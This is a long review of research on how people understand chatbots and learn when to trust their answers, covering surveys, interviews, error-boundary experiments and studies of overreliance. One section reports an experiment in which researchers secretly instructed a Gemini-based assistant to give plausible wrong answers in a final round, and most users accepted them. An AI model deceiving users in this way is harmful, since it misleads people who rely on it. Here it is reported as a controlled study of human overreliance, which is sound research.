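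Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. They think this is because people who don't know how a system works are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. If they are right, the people most eager to use a chatbot may be among those least able to foresee its errors.

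The first wave of the Rutgers University survey seems at first to contradict this. *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that, among nearly 4,800 people surveyed in late 2024, adults with more education and income knew more about AI and were also more likely to use and trust it. On an eight-statement test of AI knowledge, 29% of people with graduate degrees scored high, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. Graduate degree holders were also more likely to trust AI to act in the public interest (60%, compared with 47% of all adults).

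Both findings could be true. Graduates are more likely to have jobs that expose them to AI, but among people with the same level of education, the less informed might still be more eager to use it. The surveys also measured different attitudes. One measured trust in AI to serve the public interest, and the other measured desire to use it for tasks such as writing letters. Neither study shows that less informed people accept more wrong answers, since someone eager to use a chatbot may still check its output.

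### What people say in interviews

Poll respondents have to choose from a list of answers that someone else wrote. Interviewers can let people explain the system in their own words, but they usually talk to too few people to measure how common each belief is.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who used chatbots for information on sexual and reproductive health. Many were unsure how the chatbots produced their answers, and they often assumed that the system searched databases or rephrased online sources. Someone who thinks a chatbot rewords stored facts will not be surprised when a repeated question gets a differently worded answer, and so will see no reason to stop believing that it looked the facts up.

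Privacy researchers have also asked people to draw how chatbots work. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to book a hotel in New York, stopping just before completing the booking. Each participant then sketched where their information had gone and explained the drawing. The researchers found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company. Participants had simpler and more consistent pictures of ChatGPT, which relied on another company's booking service, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more.

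These drawings show how people picture the flow of data, but not how they think an answer arises. In pilot sessions, participants kept getting inconsistent responses, partly because each worded the request differently. The researchers therefore handed out prompts that they had tested for fairly consistent results, and showed everyone the same screenshot of a successful booking. That made sense for a study of privacy, but it removed the variation that might have shown how people interpret changing answers.

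Other interviewees describe the chatbot as a kind of person. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, participants knew the AI was an information-processing system but felt as if they were chatting with a friend. The study calls their mental models "artificial humans". Some also described the AI as objective and unbiased. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants speculated about the technical design but also credited the model with intentions, goals or social motives.

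The number of people who hold such views is uncertain. In Verasight's September 2025 poll of 353 US adults, *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Some of the rest may have been unsure whether it has intentions.

*How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025) comes closer to the question of variable answers by studying how people respond when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Participants had seen ChatGPT as a soothing and polite partner, but after the nonsense they saw it as either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. Nonsense is an extreme case, however, and rare in current chatbots. A chatbot that answers 1998 one day and 1999 the next is far less alarming, and users may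 not notice the change.

### What computer engineering students believe

The most direct evidence about repeated questions comes from *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), a written survey of 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked the students to describe a hallucination they had seen and to explain how they recognise hallucinations and why models produce them. One researcher sorted the comments into themes and the other checked the sorting.

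Their explanations reflected four mental models. Some students pictured a search engine that invents an answer when its database has none. Others described a predictor that continues statistical patterns, or a system that cannot judge whether its output is true because it does not understand it. A smaller group blamed poorly written prompts. Most comments attributed hallucinations to the way models generate text, and over 40% of those mentioned probability or next-word prediction. Still, some students close to finishing a computer engineering degree thought the model looked up answers in a database.

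The students also described how they find errors. In just over half of the 96 usable comments, they relied on impressions, such as an answer seeming illogical or too general. The rest described checks, of which 70% used outside sources such as lecture slides and 30% (about 13 comments) went back to the same model. Some of these students asked the model for a source or its confidence, and some repeated the question. One wrote that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge".

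That rule is sensible, since an error is more likely when the answer changes. But a student who thinks that a model either guesses or recalls may take a stable answer for recalled knowledge, and so accept errors that the model repeats every time. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not test this. Their students reported what they do, under their own names and in a university setting, and the study did not measure how many errors they caught.

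### Different kinds of expertise

Software developers, machine-learning researchers and doctors bring different kinds of expertise to a chatbot's answers. Nobody seems to have asked all three groups the same questions about how chatbots behave, so any comparison has to draw on studies with different aims.

Computing experience appears to make strange output less disturbing. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Rapp and colleagues found that people with a computer science background or extensive experience with language models treated an unpredictable response as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord. The experienced users' view is closer to the truth, but calling the response an error can also mislead, because sampling is meant to produce different replies. Someone who thinks of variation as a bug may expect the next version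 to remove it. Some of the students in Abu Dhabi attributed hallucinations to faulty code.

Developers can also be wrong about the settings they control. Many expect a temperature of 0 to give repeatable output, but tests by Atil and colleagues contradicted this. Lay users don't have this expectation. Developers' great advantage is that they can run the code a chatbot gives them and see whether it works, which helps them catch errors whatever they believe about the model.

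Machine-learning specialists know how sampling works but disagree about whether language models understand language. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds these models, split almost evenly on the question. The survey is several years old, and opinion may have changed since. But the split is a reason to be cautious about calling it a misconception when users say that a chatbot "understands". Users make a practical mistake when they draw the wrong conclusions from that belief, for example that a system which understands a question will answer it consistently and honestly.

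The same review describes research comparing people by field, which found that those with expertise in AI were more aware of the limits of text generation and of problems with privacy and explainability. Translators, interpreters and others with expertise in language were more cautious about using the tools at all. A translator may be wary of a chatbot because it produces bad translations, without having any theory of how it generates text. In the terms used earlier, the AI expert has the better structural model, although the translator may well have the better functional one, at least for translation.

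People often spot an error because they know the subject. The students in Abu Dhabi mostly reported hallucinations in programming and other technical topics, and Shoufan and Esmaeil attribute this to the students' ability to recognise mistakes there. They presumably missed some in subjects they knew less well, so their reports can't be used to tell where the model makes most of its errors.

Training in a subject gives only limited protection against AI errors, though. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a 2025 study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex clinical cases. Trainees are not specialists, and how poor those scores are depends on how many of the answers were false. But the lower accuracy on complex cases is worrying, because trainees are most likely to want help with those cases.

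### What each misconception implies about asking again

Discussions of how people see chatbots often mention four mistaken beliefs: that chatbots look answers up in a database, follow a script, know things as a person does, or answer at random. Each belief would lead a user to expect something different when repeating a question. Most of the links from belief to behaviour in the table are inferences, because surveys record what people believe and not what they do when two answers conflict.

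| Picture | Expected result of asking again | Likely mistake | Evidence for the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | Same facts, perhaps in new words | Overreliance on stable answers; a changed one looks like a fault or an update | Inferred |
| Script | Same text, or another approved version | Overreliance, because someone must have checked it | Inferred |
| Human-like knower | Same facts, unless it has changed its mind | Overreliance on fluent answers; dismissal after a strange one | Partly observed |
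| Pure chance | Any answer, true or false | Dismissal of good answers | Inferred |

The belief that generative AI looks up answers in a database is probably the hardest to correct, because experience seems to confirm it. In the earlier worked example, a user who expected the same answer each time would get it nine times out of ten, but would also accept 150 wrong answers. When the answers differed, the same user might dismiss the first as out of date and believe the second, which is no more likely to be right.

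Believing that a chatbot's answers are scripted may be more dangerous for a first answer than for a repeat. If a company's staff wrote every response in advance, they presumably checked it, so a reader would have little reason to check it again. This belief is hard to keep after using a real chatbot, which responds to odd requests that no one could have prepared for, but a looser version may survive. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 42% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. They could have meant that programmers decide each answer, or only that a chatbot waits for instructions, which is largely correct.

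People who think of generative AI as a human-like knower can explain a changed answer as they would a friend's. The friend has perhaps thought again or learned something, so the second answer deserves more belief than the first. That reasoning is wrong when the answers are two random draws at the same question, because neither is an improvement on the other. Similarly, Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that when a student objects and the model apologises and changes its answer, the student may think the error has gone, although the model may only have agreed with them.

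Experimental evidence supports part of the link to overreliance. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. However, the researchers changed the chatbot's style rather than users' beliefs about how it works, and the result concerns trust, not reliance. Rapp and colleagues' interviews show the opposite reaction, in which seeing the chatbot as human-like led to fear when it produced nonsense. The same human-like picture could therefore lead a person to believe a chatbot too much at some times and too little at others.

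The evidence that people think chatbots answer purely by chance is the weakest. None of Searchlight's four options described this view, but the correct option contained the word "guessing", so some of the 28% who chose it may have meant that the chatbot picks words with no regard to truth. Anyone who fully held that view would reject every answer, right or wrong. More plausibly, a user who has heard that chatbots are random might reject both replies if one gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and the other as New York City, although both are correct.

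The belief that good prompts guarantee the truth is also relevant, alongside these four. It suggests that an answer changes because the question changed, so a user who meets an error will reword the request until the reply looks right. Rewording can improve the answer, since models do respond to wording. But the user is then judging the reply by whether it agrees with what they already thought, and credits the prompt for an answer that nobody has checked. This link is also an inference, but it is worth testing given the 18% who hold the belief and the 31% who neither accept nor reject it.

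Even people's stated distrust of AI is a weak guide to what they will do. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% of Americans said they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, yet 51% said they use AI for research. Two months later, more than a quarter of the 1,501 adults in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. Some of those answers were surely correct, and others were too trivial to be worth checking. People may also forget doing this or be reluctant to admit it.

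Researchers can learn more about behaviour by watching people use a system before asking them to explain it. In the think-aloud interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants used ChatGPT to answer three questions with known solutions. They could send follow-up messages and open as many new chats as they liked, and they had to say how confident they were in their final answer. Only afterwards did the interviewer ask how they thought ChatGPT generates its responses. This order lets researchers compare people's beliefs about the system with whether they asked it again and whether their final answer was right.

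## Experiments on learning when a system will fail

People can use a system well without knowing how it works, as long as they learn when it fails. They can learn this from experience only if the failures follow some pattern and they find out afterwards which outputs were wrong. To test how well people learn this, researchers build simulated systems and control when the systems fail. Most of these experiments don't use a language model, and the earliest come from research on industrial automation.

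### Constant and variable faults

In both experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (2020) describes the task in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Operators had to heat raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Colder milk recirculated, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators controlled the heating by hand, but could either set the pump's flow rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

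Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered the operators' trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, so after a long period without faults they could be less likely to notice a new one.

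Some of the faults were constant and others varied. A pump with a constant fault might deliver 10% more than the operator requested. That is a large error, but an operator who wants 110 litres can ask for 100. Operators can't correct for an error that changes at random in this way. According to Lee, operators in the original experiments tended to trust the pump more with experience when it was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. This suggests that people can accept a system that is often wrong if they can predict its errors.

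Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, but the pattern did not hold. Trust rose with experience both when the pump was exact and when its error varied. The type of pump fault had no significant effect on overall trust, but a faulty display did. Students rated their trust at 83 out of 100 when the displayed flow rate was correct and 75 when it was randomly wrong.

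The size of the faults may explain the difference. Lee's constant fault was 10%, while the variable one had a standard deviation of only 2%. Students processed 95% of the milk successfully with the variable fault and 91% with the constant one, and Lee suggests that these scores influenced their trust. Three of the 12 students crashed the plant and Lee excluded their data, which left nine people, too few to overturn the original finding. Even so, a small unpredictable error may bother people less than a large predictable one. Lee's students also left the pump on automatic for 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment.

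A pump that runs slightly fast is unlike a chatbot's answer, which a reader often has to accept or reject as a whole.

### Marvin and the error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied that kind of decision with a game. Workers hired online, 25 for each condition, had to decide whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin made a recommendation. The worker could accept it or click a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing.

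| Worker's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Gain 4 cents | Lose 16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*, accepting its advice earns on average

$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16 \text{ cents}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. Workers should therefore reject advice that is right three times out of four. More generally, if a right answer gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, accepting pays when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who saves two minutes by accepting a chatbot's right answer, and loses 30 minutes by accepting a wrong one, needs it to be right more than 94% of the time (30/32).

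The rule for which objects were defective was random, so workers could not learn to do the task themselves. They could make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary. Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function that gives "true" for each input where the system's output is correct and "false" for each input where it is not. The worker's mental model is a similar function that can use only the features the worker sees.

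Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour, but one worker learned this only gradually. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on those but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several losses later, the worker was overriding Marvin on small blue circles too, but then made a mistake on a red one before treating all small circles alike. Most of the mistakes came before round 45. The learning was gradual even though the rule had just two parts, the objects had three visible features, and the game revealed the result of every choice.

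Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the boundary was, which they call parsimony. The boundary "red and square" is one combination of features, while "red and square, or small and circular" is two. Teams earned more with one combination than with two, though the paper charts the difference without giving its size. Teams also generally earned less as the number of visible features grew, since workers had more possible explanations to rule out.

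The other property was stochasticity. A boundary is non-stochastic if some pattern separates all the errors from all the correct outputs. It becomes more stochastic as exceptions appear, with Marvin sometimes right about objects that fit the error pattern or wrong about objects that don't. The table shows the four versions workers saw, with the average result of accepting advice, calculated from the payoffs above.

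| Errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Accepting when the object fits | Accepting when it does not | Share of workers making the best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

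Exceptions inside the pattern slowed workers down but did not stop them from learning, whereas errors on both sides of the boundary almost did. In the version with errors on both sides, a worker who knew and followed the pattern would have made the right call on 85% of objects, even judged with hindsight, so a figure near 50% is poor.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that workers found the two-sided boundary hard to learn, but the payoffs suggest a second reason for the result. In that version, accepting advice on a "safe" object earned only one cent on average, so workers who clicked "compute" every time gave up very little. Some may have seen the pattern and decided that accepting the advice wasn't worth the risk. Good advice went unused either way, which matters for oversight, but the result doesn't clearly distinguish failure to learn the boundary from having little incentive to do so.

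The researchers also report that in the 70% version fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin on rounds when it was right, and they treat this as a sign of a poor mental model. But if the objects in those rounds fitted the pattern, not trusting Marvin was the correct policy, because it was right about such objects only 30% of the time.

Before the analysis, the researchers removed the workers whose performance was in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. Some of those removed may have tried hard and failed to learn, which is what the experiment was meant to detect. The curves therefore probably make learning look easier than it is for ordinary people. The comparison between conditions is less affected, but it uses small groups, with about 19 workers in each if the removals were spread evenly.

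Marvin was also a classifier, a program that assigns each object to a category, rather than a text generator. Its inputs had a handful of visible features, its advice had two possible values, and workers immediately saw whether they had been right to accept it. By contrast, a question to a chatbot has no short list of features to check for a pattern, the answer can be partly wrong, and users never discover many of the errors.

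A system can have a stochastic error boundary even if its output doesn't vary. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input may still seem to fail at random, because it has information that the user lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of patients who look alike to a doctor but differ in the data that the program uses. Similarly, the effects of rewording that Faghih and colleagues measured could look to chatbot users like exceptions to any pattern of errors they had noticed, including both unexpected failures and unexpected successes, even if sampling added no variation.

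Few researchers have followed up this work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still notes that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update breaks what users have learned

An error boundary that a user has learned stays useful only as long as the system keeps failing in the same cases. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update changes those cases. They call an update compatible if the new version still gets right what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues report in *Beyond Accuracy* that the main result was that an incompatible update can make the team of person and system perform worse, even if it makes the system more accurate.

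An example with Marvin's payoffs and invented accuracy figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user has learned exactly which ones. The new version is right on 90. It fixes 18 of the 20 old errors but makes 8 new ones among the 80 cases the old version got right. Its compatibility, the share of those 80 cases it still gets right, is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

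| What the user does | Earnings with the old version | Earnings with the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all 100 answers | 0 cents | 200 cents |
| Accepts only the 80 that used to be safe | 320 cents | 160 cents |
| Knows the current boundary exactly | 320 cents | 360 cents |

The user who sticks to what they learned earns half as much as before, although the system has improved. They do worse than someone who knows nothing about the boundary and accepts every answer. The new errors reduce the user's earnings because they fall in the cases the user no longer checks.

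On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that the machine-learning methods of the time did not produce compatible updates by themselves. They proposed a training objective that penalises errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

A chatbot's developer could not list everything that users have learned to trust. Users would also find it harder to notice that the system has changed. A Marvin worker who suddenly starts losing money on large squares has good evidence of a change, but a chatbot user who gets a different answer from last week's can't easily tell an update from ordinary variation. A user who attributes every difference to chance could keep relying on an outdated mental model for a long time.

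### Giving up on an adviser after an error

People can also draw too broad a conclusion from an error, deciding that a system is no good at all instead of learning where it fails. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes the finding, participants who had watched an algorithm perform and make mistakes preferred to rely on human judgement, although the algorithm was better on average.

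The usual explanation for why people abandon an algorithm after an error is that they expected it to perform better than it does, so the error shocks them. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people may also be right to lower their opinion of the algorithm but forget that they would make mistakes on the same problems. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, a person who drops the algorithm after an error gets ten fewer answers right in every hundred.

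An important limitation of the experiments is that participants decided only once whether to delegate to the algorithm, and they did not find out what followed from their choice. Because they could not choose to trust the algorithm on some cases and override it on others, their decision can't show whether experience of errors had taught them anything about the error boundary.

Steyvers and Kumar report that more recent studies, in which people made repeated decisions, did not confirm a general aversion to algorithms. In one by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), participants' reliance on the AI depended on their own confidence, the AI's confidence and how well it had performed overall, and their strategy was close to optimal. Participants in a study by Kelly and colleagues (2023) generally expected AI to beat other humans across many kinds of trivia question, so people don't always expect too little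 of it.

Research on automation also suggests that people can regain trust after a fault. In an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), described in Lee's thesis, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault continued. In Lee's own experiments, which included a driving simulator, trust could recover once the machine worked without errors. Dismissal may therefore be a common first reaction that fades if people keep using the system, but those who give up after the first error don't get the experience that might change their minds.

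None of these experiments tested whether a changed answer has the same effect as a known error. If it does, harmless variation, such as the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, could lead people to stop relying on a system that has made no errors.

People can learn something about a system's accuracy even when nobody tells them which answers were right. Steyvers and Kumar cite experiments in which participants judged an adviser by its answers to questions they felt sure about themselves. A historian can judge a chatbot the same way by asking about a period they know well. But the historian mainly needs help with other subjects, and accurate answers about the French Revolution are useful evidence about the chatbot's accuracy in chemistry only if accuracy in the two subjects is correlated.

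### From one answer to the next question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people who have seen a language model get one question right or wrong change their expectations about another question. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the relationship between what people see and what they then expect.

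The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of such judgements, covering 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. People's generalisations were consistent enough that software could predict, from the text of the questions, when the answer to one would change people's expectations about another. The researchers then compared these expectations with what the models got right. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

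A more accurate model can leave users worse off if they trust it on more of the questions it gets wrong. Suppose two imaginary models each face 100 questions under Marvin's payoffs. The weaker one is right on only 60, but its failures are where people expect them. Users trust it on 50 questions, of which it gets 48 right, and earn (48 × 4) − (2 × 16) = 160 cents. The stronger one is right on 80. Impressed by its successes, users trust it on 90 questions, of which it gets 76 right and 14 wrong, and earn only (76 × 4) − (14 × 16) = 80 cents.

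People generalise in this way with good reason, because it works well for judging other people. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost always do simple arithmetic. Language models have not always followed this pattern, so the same habit may give users a false picture of a model's error boundary. The habit fits the belief, common in the interviews described earlier, that a chatbot knows things as a person does.

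The models in the study are now old, and newer models' failures may be easier for people to predict. The study also measured people's expectations and worked out the consequences, rather than observing people using a model for their own tasks. Still, the problem can arise with any model whose successes are a poor guide to its failures, not just GPT-4.

A single observation is even less informative when answers vary. Two users could ask the same coin-flip question from the earlier worked example and reach opposite conclusions about how good the model is at that kind of question, because one happened to get a correct answer and the other a wrong one.

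### A helpful assistant that turns wrong

People may also generalise from a system's past behaviour to its future behaviour. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real language model in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people in the US and UK to answer nine questions about news and history in three rounds. Everyone could watch the short online videos that contained the answers. Two of the three groups could also ask an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the videos.

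One of these groups had a helpful assistant throughout. The other group's assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but in the third the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, and more than 90% of its answers were wrong. Participants could discover this by watching the relevant part of the video, which took at most a few minutes.

In the third round, people with the deceptive assistant answered 45% of the questions about short videos, and 60% of those about long ones, without having watched the part that contained the answer. Only around 20% of these answers were right. For long videos, the corresponding figure was about 85% with a helpful assistant and 50% with no assistant. People who had watched the relevant part did much better, with accuracy only five to nine percentage points below that of people with no assistant.

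Participants rated their confidence at around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so their confidence barely discriminated between the assistant's right answers and its wrong ones. Asking users how sure they were would not have revealed that anything had gone wrong.

A minority did become more careful. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video on 15.7% of questions when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. For long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. The deceptive assistant also saved less time, presumably because some people stopped to check. For short videos, its users were slightly slower than people with no assistant.

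The comparison between those who watched and those who didn't needs some caution, because participants chose whether to watch, and the ones who did may have been more careful in other ways. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are firmer evidence, and they show that the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy overall.

Møller and colleagues attribute their findings to trust built up in the helpful rounds. This is plausible, because the share of questions on which people relied on the assistant without watching the answer rose from the first round to the third, by 15 points for short videos and 17 for long ones. But because no group met the deceptive assistant in the first round, the experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from good experience and how much from a general willingness to believe a fluent answer. People may also have watched less because they were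 getting tired.

Anyone who asked one question per item could have received at most six good answers before the change, and six good answers are weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get six in a row right about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). Under Marvin's payoffs, accepting that assistant's advice would earn nothing on average.

The change was cruder than anything users normally face, since ordinary chatbots don't switch from nearly always right to nearly always wrong and aren't designed to deceive. This made the task easier in one respect, because anyone who caught a single false answer had good reason to doubt the rest of the round. But participants had little time to learn. The Marvin worker needed about 45 rounds, with a result after each one, to learn that the system was unreliable on small circles. People in the video experiment had three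 questions, and most would have had to check an answer they saw no reason to doubt to find out whether the assistant was wrong.

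## Experiments that teach or frame how the system works

In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, people had to discover the assistant's errors themselves, and many did not. Explaining the system in advance might work better, and research on other machines offers some support for this. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, cite evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who know only how to operate it. Drivers who understand the logic can often predict when the car will fail to slow down. It is less clear whether the same is true of language models.

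### A cover letter with planted errors

Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. Everyone applied for the same invented customer service job, with 15 minutes to write and five more on request. In the program they used, CoAuthor, pressing Tab brought up to five ways to continue the letter, and writers could insert one or ignore them all. They could also type instructions such as "highlight digital skills" in a separate box.

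The researchers had a language model add one grammar or spelling mistake to each of two in every five suggestions. They chose this kind of mistake because people mostly agree on what counts as one and can easily fix it.

A random half of the participants (the usage group) watched a four-minute video on how to use CoAuthor. The other half (the mechanism group) watched a nine-minute version that also explained that a language model writes a set of possible continuations, that the program filters these before showing them, and that the text in the editor and the instruction box shapes what the model writes. Both videos taught a functional model, and the longer one added a structural model. The researchers expected the mechanism group to steer CoAuthor better, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write cleaner letters.

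The table shows the main differences in knowledge, behaviour and opinion. The last column gives *p*, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two videos had the same effect.

| Measure | Usage group | Mechanism group | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew that the program filters suggestions | 21% | 79% | below 0.001 |
| Knew that suggestions are likely continuations of the text | 75% | 92% | 0.125 |
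| Knew that one model handles both the letter and the instructions | 25% | 67% | 0.004 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 (one-sided) |

The longer video clearly taught people something, but it had the least effect on the item closest to sampling, that suggestions are likely continuations, because most of the usage group already got that item right.

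To measure errors, the researchers ran the finished letters through the grammar checker Grammarly and divided the number of corrections it suggested by the number of words. The usage group averaged 0.016 corrections per word, or about five in a 300-word letter. The mechanism group's average was two thirds of a standard deviation higher (*d* = 0.67), which is roughly two more errors per letter if letters varied about equally in both groups. A randomly chosen letter from the mechanism group would have more errors than one from the usage group about 68% of the time.

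The groups were otherwise similar. They requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and two of the researchers rated their letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. Both groups also screened out many of the errors. Planted errors appeared in 40% of the suggestions offered, but in a much smaller share of those that either group accepted.

### Did the explanation cause overtrust?

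Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. The mechanism group did find CoAuthor easier to use, and one member said they could "either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad". Someone that confident might well read the suggestions less carefully.

But the questionnaire did not ask about trust, and the ease-of-use result did not meet the stricter threshold the team set because it was testing five such measures. All the participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and both groups disagreed that the suggestions were error-free, with average ratings of 1.71 and 2.13 out of 5. Since the mechanism group knew there were errors, any overconfidence was probably about how easily they would catch them.

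The extra five minutes of video could also explain the result. Five of the 24 people in the mechanism group did not correctly answer whether CoAuthor relies on AI, while everyone in the usage group did. The researchers think people misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If the video tired them, they might also have missed spelling mistakes for that reason.

Native language is another possible cause. By chance, 16 people in the usage group were native English speakers, compared with ten in the mechanism group. Participants typed about 60% of each letter themselves, so Grammarly's error counts included mistakes that had nothing to do with the assistant. The researchers reported no check of whether native language affected the errors in the finished letters. They did check its effect on the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word, and including it raised the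 *p* value from 0.015 to 0.073, though part of that change may come from using a different statistical test.

The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory. The team added it to explain the unexpected result and did not correct for testing more than one measure. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with planted errors making up 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the usage video and 11% for those who saw the explanation. The pilot is too small to outweigh the result from 48 people, but the reversal shows how much this measure can vary between small samples.

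The study's most important limitation for the question of oversight is that the planted errors came from a second, hidden request for a model to insert them, not from the text continuation described in the video. Language models rarely misspell words by themselves, so someone who understood the models well would have had less reason to look for spelling mistakes. The lesson about filtering may have further reduced the reason to check, because a viewer could reasonably have assumed that the filter removed errors as well as duplicates and blocked content.

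A rough 95% interval for the explanation's effect on the finished letters runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations toward more errors. Unless the language imbalance hid a real improvement, the explanation probably did not make people much better at catching these mistakes. The evidence that it made them worse is weaker, because the effect may have been trivial.

Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers put less effort into describing the system and more into features that indicate the quality of suggestions or prompt users to reflect. That may be good advice, but the comparison between the groups did not test it, because all participants used the same interface.

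### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three comparable videos, all under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and primer on how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group of participants saw no video.

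The first study measured the beliefs of 470 US adults in November 2024. People who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Their ratings across 40 capacities averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But they trusted the output least, at 4.31 out of 7, while people who saw the tool video trusted it most, at 4.77.

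In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited another 604 people to see whether the videos affected behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. Each question came with a reply of about 100 words from "Theta", an invented AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. They made half of the replies right and half wrong and, separately, made half of them contradict themselves. One reply about Port Royal stated that diving was possible, then that the government had completely banned it, and then that tour companies took divers there.

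The paper calls such replies "inconsistent", but the contradiction is within a single reply. Nobody saw Theta answer the same question twice, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about output variability.

The main measure was how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. The answers matched on about 75% of questions, with no significant difference between the four groups. All four groups agreed less often with contradictory replies, and overall agreement fell from 85% to 62%. The group that had seen the machine video had the largest drop, 30 points (from 87% to 57%). The overall averages imply a drop of roughly 20 points for the other three groups. This result is statistically more secure than the cover letter experiment's because the analysis was preregistered and the sample was far larger.

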